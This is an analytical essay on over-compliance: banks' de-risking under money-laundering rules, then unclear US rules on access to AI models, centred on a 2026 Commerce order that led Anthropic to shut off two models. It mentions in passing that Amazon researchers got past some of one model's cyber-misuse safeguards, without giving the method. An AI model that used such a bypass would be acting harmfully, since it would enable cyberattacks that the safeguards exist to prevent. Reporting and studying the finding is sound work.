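This is strong evidence that losing a correspondent harms exporters, but much weaker evidence about why the correspondents left. Even the 17-country comparison counts correspondents lost from 2011 to 2016, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not directly measure how much the BNP fine sped up the exits.

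### The case against blaming money-laundering rules

Nance and colleagues accept that banks withdrew and regard the loss of financial services as a serious problem. But they doubt that money-laundering rules were the main cause, or that the damage was as widespread as critics had predicted.

Part of their case is that the heaviest losses were not consistently in the places with the worst reputations for money laundering, where one might expect them if banks were avoiding that risk. The value of payments fell in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Norway. Every place except Ireland on an influential list of 22 offshore financial centres lost links, but two-thirds of those 21 handled more payments in 2019 than in 2011.

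No single cause explains the pattern, but the heavy losses on small islands would be expected if the fixed cost of checks drives banks out of small markets first. Both stricter regulation and a shortage of trained staff would raise that cost, so the map does not show whether the rules were to blame.

Nance and colleagues' evidence on migrants' remittances is more reassuring. The average cost of sending $200 fell from about 9.5% in 2009 to 7.2% at the end of 2017, although critics had warned that sending money home would become more expensive. Between 2016 and 2020, the total sent grew faster than in almost any other period since 1990. In Latin America and the Caribbean, where banks had lost the most correspondents, the cost rose slightly, from 5.9% in 2018 to 6.2% in 2019. They concede that remittances might have grown faster still without de-risking. A worldwide average could also fall because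 of cheap new digital services even while some families lost the only service that reached their village.

Without the number of transfers charities sent to each region, the 2016 survey can't show whether fear of terrorist financing was the main cause of delays. Charities that reported delayed transfers named Europe most often as the destination. The Middle East and North Africa made up only 10% of the countries they mentioned, and South Asia 8%. Nance and colleagues take this as a sign that fear of terrorist financing was not the main cause. But if American charities send far more transfers to Europe, they will have more delays there even when each transfer is less likely to be delayed. The survey is more informative about the trend, since 69% of the charities thought the problem had stayed the same and only 14% thought it was getting worse, which does not suggest a growing crisis.

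The reasons given for the lost links depend on who was asked. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 95% of large international banks named concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing as a reason, compared with 48% of national banking authorities and 19% of local and regional banks. The authorities most often named low profitability (64%). The large banks made the decisions and should know why, but they also have the most to gain if governments conclude that the rules are too strict.

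### Four causes that are hard to separate

A bank may leave because its duties are unclear, because penalties have grown, because the required checks are expensive, or because the customer brings in too little money. These causes add up, as an invented case shows. A correspondent earns $60,000 a year from a small respondent. It spends $40,000 on checks and expects to pay $10,000 a year in penalties on average, so it makes a profit of $10,000. Over the next few years:

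- lower interest rates reduce its income by $3,000;
- a new legal requirement adds $3,000 to the cost of checks;
- larger fines add $3,000 to the penalties it expects;
- the bank does not know how much checking its examiner will want, so it spends another $3,000 to be safe.

The correspondent now loses $2,000 a year and closes the account. If any one of the four changes had not happened, it would have made $1,000 and kept the account open, so a manager answering a survey could truthfully blame any of them. A clearer rule would have prevented the closure, even though the unclear rule accounted for only a quarter of the extra burden. If fines had added $20,000 instead, clearer rules about the checks would not have prevented it.

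Surveys seldom separate these causes. In 2019 Borchert and colleagues asked banks in eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, the Middle East and North Africa why they had lost correspondent banks, and 91 completed the survey. The most common main reason, given by 37%, was that the business was too small to justify the cost of the additional checks, which combines low profit with costly checks. Another 32% blamed stricter enforcement, and only 3% blamed a lack of demand from their own customers. The respondents were the banks that had been dropped, so they were partly guessing at their correspondents' motives.

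The US Treasury's 2023 de-risking strategy named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions and listed unclear regulatory expectations among several others. But checks and penalties reduce a bank's profit, so low profitability can itself result from the other factors. *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* makes a similar point about FATF's lists of causes. It adds that banks often cite costs but rarely disclose a calculation for a particular customer, if they make one at all.

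Interest rates can change while a bank's legal duties stay the same, so their effect on correspondent banking can hint at whether low profit was a separate cause. The trade-finance article *EBRD takes on de-risking as Russian sanctions bite*, published by GTR, quotes István Lengyel of the banking association BACEE, who expected the end of near-zero rates to help revive correspondent banking. Another speaker had already been able to expand the business. These are only industry impressions, but they suggest that some banks had stayed away because respondent banks' deposits earned them so little.

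Nathan Sheets, a senior Treasury official, gave the most direct testimony about unclear duties in a 2015 speech that GAO summarises. Banks had told the Treasury that they were unsure which checks their supervisors considered adequate, and worried about being punished if they got it wrong. Sheets described a gap between the standards that supervisors had announced and those that banks believed they had to meet. Nance and colleagues give an example of how such a gap can arise. In 2001, FATF called non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse, with little evidence, and it dropped the phrase in 2016. In 2018, compliance officials at a large international bank complained that US examiners still asked for a list of the non-profits it served. The bank was formally allowed to judge each charity individually, but the officials took the request as a signal that charities in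 general were dangerous customers.

### Exits that clearer rules would not prevent

Recent American findings on "debanking" are mostly about banks' policies toward particular industries, rather than the effects of unclear rules. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises the largest US banks, published preliminary findings on nine of them. It found that all nine had restricted some lawful businesses or required extra approval before serving them between 2020 and 2023. The sectors included oil and gas, coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets.

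A bank that avoids coal companies because of its environmental commitments is not over-complying in the narrow sense. Digital assets are a harder case, because US regulators had warned banks about the sector's risks. The findings show that large banks restrict whole categories of lawful customers, but not whether they do so because of fear of regulators, concern about reputation, or their own policies.

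*'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* warns that banks may go on avoiding people and countries after a government lifts sanctions on them, because their reputations may not recover straight away. A bank may also hesitate because it does not know whether the sanctions will return after it has paid for new staff and systems. Clearer wording about what is legal today would not remove that uncertainty.

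### Does any study isolate unclear rules?

Measuring the effect of an unclear rule would require comparing two similar groups of banks that had the same customers, penalties and required checks but differed in how well they understood their duties. None of the main studies makes this comparison.

| Evidence | What the researchers compared | Causes they could not separate |
|---|---|---|
| Borchert and colleagues, exporters | Towns that lost correspondents and towns that did not | All four, since the study starts once the correspondent has left |
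| Borchert and colleagues, 17 countries | Trade before and after the BNP fine | Larger penalties, less predictable penalties and costlier checks |
| GAO | Reasons given by banks | Unclear duties, fear of penalties and the work of dealing with examiners |
| Nance and colleagues | Trends across regions, years and kinds of customer | All four, though they show that no one cause fits every place |

Two pieces of research from South Africa come closer. South African law let banks make simpler identity checks on poor customers who wanted a basic account, but many banks did not. For the first study, researchers interviewed bank compliance officers in 2011 to find out why, and tested their conclusions in two workshops. Cenfri's *Conservative compliance behaviour in South Africa* (2011) is the publisher's summary of the study, and *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* reports the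 results.

Unclear law was one of 14 reasons. When a regulation could be read in more than one way, officers tended to design procedures to satisfy every reading the regulator or a court might adopt. For example, if it was unclear whether a bank needed proof of a customer's address, the safe choice would be to ask everyone for it, including people in informal settlements who had none.

Many of the other reasons would remain even if the law were perfectly clear. Some banks would have had to rebuild their computer systems to treat poor customers differently. Others expected the law to become stricter and did not want to change their procedures twice. Foreign-owned banks followed the rules of their parent companies. Where the law left a decision to the bank's judgement, managers often set a rigid internal rule because they did not trust counter staff to use discretion correctly. Officers also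 worried about personal penalties and harm to their careers, and some thought regulators would not tolerate honest mistakes.

The study is good evidence that unclear law can lead to over-compliance, since the people who designed the procedures described how it happened. It cannot show how much unclear law matters, because the researchers did not weigh the 14 reasons against each other. It was also about how strictly banks checked people, and only indirectly about whether banks turned people away.

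In 2017 South Africa replaced its fixed list of checks with a standard under which each bank judges the risk for itself. FinMark Trust's *Assessing the impact of the shift to a risk-based approach to AML/CTF* (2021) found that banks were then able to serve more low-risk South African customers. Some people had feared that the change would make exclusion worse, as it might have if vague duties were the main cause. However, the effect of vagueness can't be separated from that of lighter duties, because the new law also let banks do fewer checks on low-risk customers. The lighter duties may have outweighed any harm from vagueness. Regulators still believed that large institutions were de-risking, which the institutions did not admit.

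Migrants gained less from the new money-laundering law. In principle, it let banks open accounts for migrant workers, but banks believed that immigration law required proof of the right to work, and exchange-control rules required a South African identity document for some transfers abroad. When FinMark Trust's researchers sent people to pose as customers, the commercial banks asked for proof of the right to work, but some licensed money-transfer firms accepted a passport for remittances and basic banking. The institutions were subject to the same laws but disagreed about which took precedence, so whether migrants got an account depended on where they applied.

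## Which rules on access to AI are unclear?

The rules on access to AI are much newer than those for banks, which still disagree about their duties despite having examiners' manuals and decades of enforcement to go by. Most of the American rules on AI access come from export law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. AI providers also have to consider sanctions, voluntary agreements with the White House, and official warnings that are not law. Some of these rules may not cover online access. Others are exact about which customers they restrict, but leave unclear how thoroughly a provider must check whether a customer is one of them.

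### Is using a model over the internet an export?

A US company needs a licence to export certain goods, software and technology. The law also treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export. For example, if a chip designer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian colleague who has no green card, the company may need the same licence as if it had sent the blueprints to Brazil.

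The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 (more after yearly inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

BIS can also tell a single company, by confidential letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such an "is-informed" letter takes effect at once and without public consultation, so even a firm that knows the regulations well can't predict it. BIS used one on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

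Whether online access to an AI model is an export depends largely on what "release" means. Someone who uses a model online sends text and gets text back, while the model stays on the provider's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not a release because it reveals no technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports.

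BIS took a similar position on cloud services in 2009 and again in 2014, when it said that renting out computing capacity over the internet falls outside the export rules. It also held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, provided they can't download the software and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An ordinary accounting program easily meets these conditions, but an AI provider can't be as sure that users receive no controlled technology, because a model may write out technical information that the provider never stored as a document.

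Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

| What the government controls | Whose access it would affect | How well it fits export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Foreign employees who handle the files | Well, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Certain answers, such as help with controlled cyberattack software | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguably, since "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item |
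| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtfully, since export law has not traditionally covered remote use of software |

He calls the government's legal authority plausible, but mainly because of the first two rows. He thinks that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to present it as a precaution and show that the provider's filters were not good enough to stop the dangerous answers.

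The Harvard essay argues that even this is strained. The June letter named the models, not particular answers, and an answer that nobody has requested yet is at most potential access. The regulations also do not count giving someone object code as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. This weakens a possible government reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

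This last comparison is helpful but not decisive, because the exception specifically covers object code and a court might decline to extend it to AI models. For everyday uses, such as a French engineer in Ohio asking for help with a spreadsheet, the essay's argument is stronger, since BIS's statements had supported the same view for years. The law is much less settled if the engineer asks for something that could help build a controlled product. A provider that wanted to be safe would have to judge both the answer and the recipient's nationality.

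A court may eventually have to decide. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on June 23 after losing access to the models, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate rather than sue, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

Accounts differ on what happened to an earlier control on weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded this rule immediately on returning to office, while the Harvard essay dates the rescission to May 2025. That May, however, Commerce told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal later, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues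 Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally repeal the old rule until November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which adds that the government had never enforced it. The repeal removed the control-list entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For a year and a half before the repeal, the regulations had contained a control that the government had promised not to apply. The repeal still leaves providers with some uncertainty, because BIS can restrict an unlisted model through an is-informed letter.

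Congress may settle the question of remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote access to controlled US technology. The act was still pending in early December, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that export law did not already cover such access. The vote is some evidence of that, but one chamber's view in 2026 can't determine what a 2018 statute means. Even if the act passes, it might not settle the question for AI models, because it applies to controlled technology and Commerce has just taken model weights off the control list.

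European law raises part of the same problem. Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, exporting software or technology includes making it available in electronic form to people outside the EU. If a company in Paris lets someone in Brazil run a listed program on its server but not download it, the wording could be read as covering this or not. The rule depends on where people are, though, so the company would not need to know the citizenship of a user in Lyon.

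### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The rule that repealed the control on weights also created a new control on computing power. A company already needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a Chinese firm, but that firm could rent the same chips in a data centre in a third country. Commerce explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to close this gap.

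Since November 19, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it starts serving such a company on that scale.

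The rule sets a numerical threshold for "significant", which Morrison Foerster put at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Chips in different buildings count together if the data centres are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system.

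Suppose a data centre in Norway has only one customer with any Chinese connection. The rule would apply to different customers as follows:

| Customer | H100s it rents | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo subsidiary of a Beijing company | 500 | No |
| The same subsidiary | 500 here and 500 at a linked data centre | Yes |
| Shanghai online shop, only to recommend products | 1,000 | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |
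| Dutch company with a Chinese investor who holds 15% | 1,000 | No, if its headquarters and ultimate parent are Dutch |

The Dutch company is the difficult customer, even though the licence requirement does not apply to it. The boundary of that requirement is fairly clear, but the duty to check is an open standard. In the rule's summary, BIS requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries. The data centre therefore has to look for a 15% stake that does not trigger the licence requirement, and "robust" does not specify when it may stop looking. If an investment fund holds the stake, for example, the data centre might have to trace the fund's own investors through several countries.

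The data centre can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" under the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a firm's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Suppose the data centre finds the 15% stake and also learns that the investor chose the Dutch company's chief executive. An official might later argue that the data centre should have realised the company was really run from Shanghai. The data centre could avoid that argument by turning the Dutch company away, and the rule doesn't penalise it for doing so.

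It is also unclear how much a data centre must do to check that customers using the exemption for recommender systems aren't training something else. The data centre can see how much computing power the Shanghai shop uses, but not necessarily what for, and the shop could train a chatbot on the same chips. The extent of the required checks will matter a great deal to Chinese retailers and social media companies.

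Data centres that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions might mean extra paperwork or no more American chips. BIS will decide applications case by case, so a data centre can't be confident of getting a licence. Morrison Foerster also warn that the rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier deployments were legal. The Wiley lawyers say export controls did not previously bar data centres from offering this kind of remote access. A company that relied on BIS's old position may now worry about business it did years ago.

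Another part of the rule is much easier to follow. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A seller can mostly apply this part by checking the delivery address and the location of the buyer's head office.

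Firms with questions would normally ask BIS, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, according to BIS's press release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Early guidance could be slower or less reliable as a result, since the officials who answer exporters may have to interpret wording they didn't write. The details may also change, because the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

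Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). A data centre that depends on Nvidia for its next chips has reason to take the warning seriously, even if it thinks it would win in court.

### The executive order and the accord

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced AI models. Developers may give the government access to a model before its release, and officials then have up to 30 days to look for cyber and other security risks. The order expressly creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement, according to HSF Kramer, so a developer can decline the review without breaking any rule.

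The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", but by late June the government had not defined the term or published the procedures for reviewing these models. The order also deals with when a model is released, not directly with who may use it, though the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, HSF Kramer cite reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations.

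HSF Kramer also question how voluntary the review is when export controls can follow. Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model before release, but the government imposed export controls anyway. HSF Kramer think staying out is risky too, because the government could respond with last-minute export controls. The order doesn't make clear what a developer would gain by joining the review or risk by refusing.

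On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. This accord is also voluntary, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

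The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. If the standards include customer checks, a precise list of which checks are enough could protect a provider that has to defend its decisions. A phrase such as "appropriate controls" would leave auditors to decide that, much as banks depend on their examiners' judgement.

### Warnings about distillation

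On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) describes distillation as common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

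Unlike breaking a regulation, ignoring an advisory carries no penalty of its own. But if a court or Congress later decided that remote access is an export, a provider that had kept serving one of the six companies could hardly claim it had no warning.

A provider can easily check customers' names, but a company that wants to distil a model can use accounts in other names. The provider would then have to recognise the company by its behaviour, for example by a very large number of systematic questions. But a university team that tests how a model answers the same 50,000 medical questions in four languages would also send 200,000 systematic requests, and these wouldn't prove what the team will do with the answers. A warning that leaves the provider to decide what looks suspicious gives it a reason to block both the company and the university team.

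### Sanctions and checks on cloud customers

Sanctions law is clearer than export law about whether it covers online services. According to the Harvard essay, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. The sanctions lists are public, so a provider knows it must not serve a listed company. Ownership is again the hard part, because the Treasury also treats a company as blocked if listed parties together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not listed.

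It is also unclear whether a legal exception called the Berman Amendment applies to AI. To protect the free exchange of information, the amendment stops the government from using its main sanctions statute to restrict "informational materials". According to the Harvard essay, a model and its answers arguably qualify, and Legion makes this argument in its lawsuit. If a court agreed, some refusals that providers now consider mandatory might turn out to be over-compliance. Few providers are likely to test this by serving a sanctioned customer.

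In January 2024, Commerce's BIS also proposed the kind of duty to verify cloud customers that Egan and Heim found missing. US cloud companies would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and their owners, and report when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could be used for cyberattacks. Each company would write its own procedures to suit its risks, as banks do. The proposal also allowed exemptions for companies with a good enough programme to deter abuse, which would have worked somewhat like a safe harbour.

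Under the proposed rule, a cloud company would first have to find out which of its customers were foreign, so it would have to question Americans too. The Biden administration left office a year after proposing the rule without finalizing it, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the part on AI training.

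## Why did an order about foreign nationals switch two models off for everyone?

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, was aimed at foreign nationals, but by that night American citizens at home had also lost access to both Anthropic models. This looks like very large-scale over-compliance, but it is a good example of the effects of unclear rules only if a clearer order would have allowed Anthropic to cut off fewer people.

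### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release of Fable 5 several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

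Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

Officials spent much of the next morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1pm, according to the company's side, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw anything. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21pm, and by about 10pm users had lost access, though Anthropic's older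 models stayed available.

On June 26 the government partly relented. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed off.

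Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter classifier. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the controls back if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Some organisations in Anthropic's Mythos programme, including foreign ones, were still waiting for access, although they no longer needed a licence. Anthropic had always chosen who could use Mythos, but it now also had a strong reason not to expand access faster than officials wanted.

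### Whom did the letter cover?

Bloomberg published Commerce's is-informed letter four days after Anthropic received it. Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick also warned of civil and criminal penalties.

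This wording combines a test of location with a test of legal status. The second test is not quite about nationality, because "foreign person" in the export regulations leaves out people with a green card, which gives permanent residence. If using a model online counts as an export at all, which lawyers dispute, the letter applied roughly as follows:

| User | Did Anthropic need a licence? |
|---|---|
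| US citizen in Ohio | No |
| Brazilian citizen in Ohio with a green card | No |
| French engineer in Ohio on a work visa | Yes |
| US citizen on holiday in Rome | Yes, because Rome is a destination abroad |
| Canadian in Toronto | Yes |

The boundary is fairly sharp, but a provider cannot tell the first three people apart by their internet addresses. A passport would not be enough either, because the Brazilian would also have to show her green card.

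Critics mostly object that the legal provisions in the letter did not fit an order of this breadth. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two of these provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

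The second provision would suit a ban on serving a Russian military spy agency, but the letter also covered people such as a Danish nurse in Chicago. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the letter didn't identify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. It also didn't identify which controlled products the models were needed to develop or use.

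Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, went further in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If it didn't, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving even the Canadian in Toronto, and the whole shutdown went beyond what the law required. But few companies would test that reading on the night they receive a letter threatening criminal penalties.

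### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead AI official, gave the government's account the day after the shutdown. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He also said the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, as Rozenshtein recounts.

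Anthropic described the situation as a misunderstanding over a minor finding. On June 12, it wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

Anthropic was a little less dismissive on June 30, when it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also shown how someone could exploit a vulnerability. This gives Sacks's phrase some basis, but every other model the company tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

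The administration had its own technical advice. A White House official told Politico that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, denied that the order had come from a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. Anthropic reports that researchers at the centre agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since very good safeguards may still fail in a way that matters, but together they make the government's case harder to assess.

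Anthropic's relations with the US government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given an earlier version of Mythos to more organisations than officials had approved. The Amazon finding may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause.

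None of this settles whether Anthropic over-complied, since a firm can over-comply with a wise order or a foolish one.

### Could Anthropic have cut off fewer people?

The quickest alternative would have been to block internet addresses outside the United States. That would have shut out the American in Rome, as the letter required, but let in the French engineer in Ohio and anyone abroad with a virtual private network. If Anthropic had kept a million American accounts open, and 3% of them belonged to people with neither citizenship nor a green card, it would have been serving 30,000 people without the required licence. At the statutory maximum of $300,000 for each violation, the fines could in theory have reached $9 billion. The Commerce Department would have been very unlikely to seek that much, but Anthropic had just had a furious argument with the administration and could not count on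 leniency.

Anthropic could also have asked users to declare their status. A tick-box takes little time to build, but even if nine out of ten foreign persons answered honestly, 3,000 of the 30,000 would remain, and the theoretical maximum penalty would still be $900 million. Anthropic could not tell from the sentence imposing the licence requirement whether it could rely on users' declarations, so it could not know whether honest mistakes would count against it. Lutnick could have solved this by adding a sentence promising not to penalise the company for false declarations that it had no reason to doubt.

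Identity documents would have been more reliable but slower. Anthropic had been working since April with Persona, which checks users' documents, but an Anthropic engineer said the checks applied only to a small subset of users, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. A driving licence would seldom have been enough, so Anthropic would have had to ask for passports, birth certificates or green cards. Many of its users were already angry about a much milder plan to check some people's ages.

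Anthropic does not know who works for its business customers. A bank in New York might have a Canadian analyst who never logs in to Claude but uses an internal research tool that sends her questions to Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to find every internal tool, automated agent and piece of software that could pass a foreign employee's request to the model, and a large company could not do this in an evening.

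The case for a narrower cutoff is strongest for Mythos 5, which had only a small number of users, all organisations that Anthropic had chosen. The company could have asked each American partner to confirm in writing that only citizens and green-card holders in the United States would use the model, and restored access as each one did. Firms that work with controlled technology already have to keep it from some of their foreign staff, so a few partners could probably have given that confirmation within days.

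Even then, Anthropic would have had to keep its own foreign employees away from the model. Rozenshtein notes that a control on the model's weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, Anthropic would have had to run one and repair the other with only part of its staff. The June 26 letter removed both obstacles by exempting the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed organisations. Commerce had evidently realised that a list of approved companies would not work if each company had to sort its staff by nationality.

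The remaining option was to ask for more time, which Amodei did before the letter came. Afterwards, the formal route was to apply for a licence, which Commerce normally reviews together with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Commerce skipped that review when it sent the letter, because is-informed letters do not need the other departments' approval. It could therefore impose the restriction in an afternoon, while Anthropic had no comparably quick way to get permission.

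### An unclear order or an impossible one?

An order can be clear and still be impossible to carry out narrowly. If a government told an AI provider to stop serving left-handed people by midnight, the provider would understand the order, but it would have no record of which hand its customers write with. It could comply only by closing the service to everyone. Clearer wording would not let it keep serving right-handed customers, though more time or a different criterion for whom to exclude might.

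The June order was largely of this kind. Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, called compliance "completely impossible" for a company with foreign-born engineers in its San Francisco office. That is an overstatement, because Anthropic did comply by switching the models off, but even a sharper definition of "foreign person" would not have let the company sort its users by nationality that evening.

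The order was unclear in two other respects. It did not specify which checks would be good enough, and it was doubtful whether online use was an export at all. The uncertainty about checks mattered more as time went on. Anthropic's explanation, which is about verifying nationality in real time, accounts for the shutdown on the night of June 12 much better than for the following two and a half weeks. By the second week, the company could probably have reopened Fable 5 to Americans who sent in a passport, if it had known that Commerce would accept this.

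Anthropic may also have had ordinary business reasons for not trying to check users' citizenship. It expected the dispute to end soon. It spoke of a misunderstanding on June 12, and six days later one of its executives said he was very confident that the models would return "in the coming days". Building a citizenship check for hundreds of millions of people makes little sense if the order may end before the check is ready.

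A more cynical explanation is that a total shutdown put pressure on the government. If only foreigners had lost access, few American voters would have noticed. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) remarks in passing that shutting down access "may also serve a political purpose", but offers no evidence that it did. Anthropic did argue its case in the statement that announced the shutdown. The lost sales may also have been smaller than they seem. Anthropic was including Fable 5 in its paid subscriptions for the first two weeks, and Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* points out that AI companies typically lose money on their most powerful models at the start.

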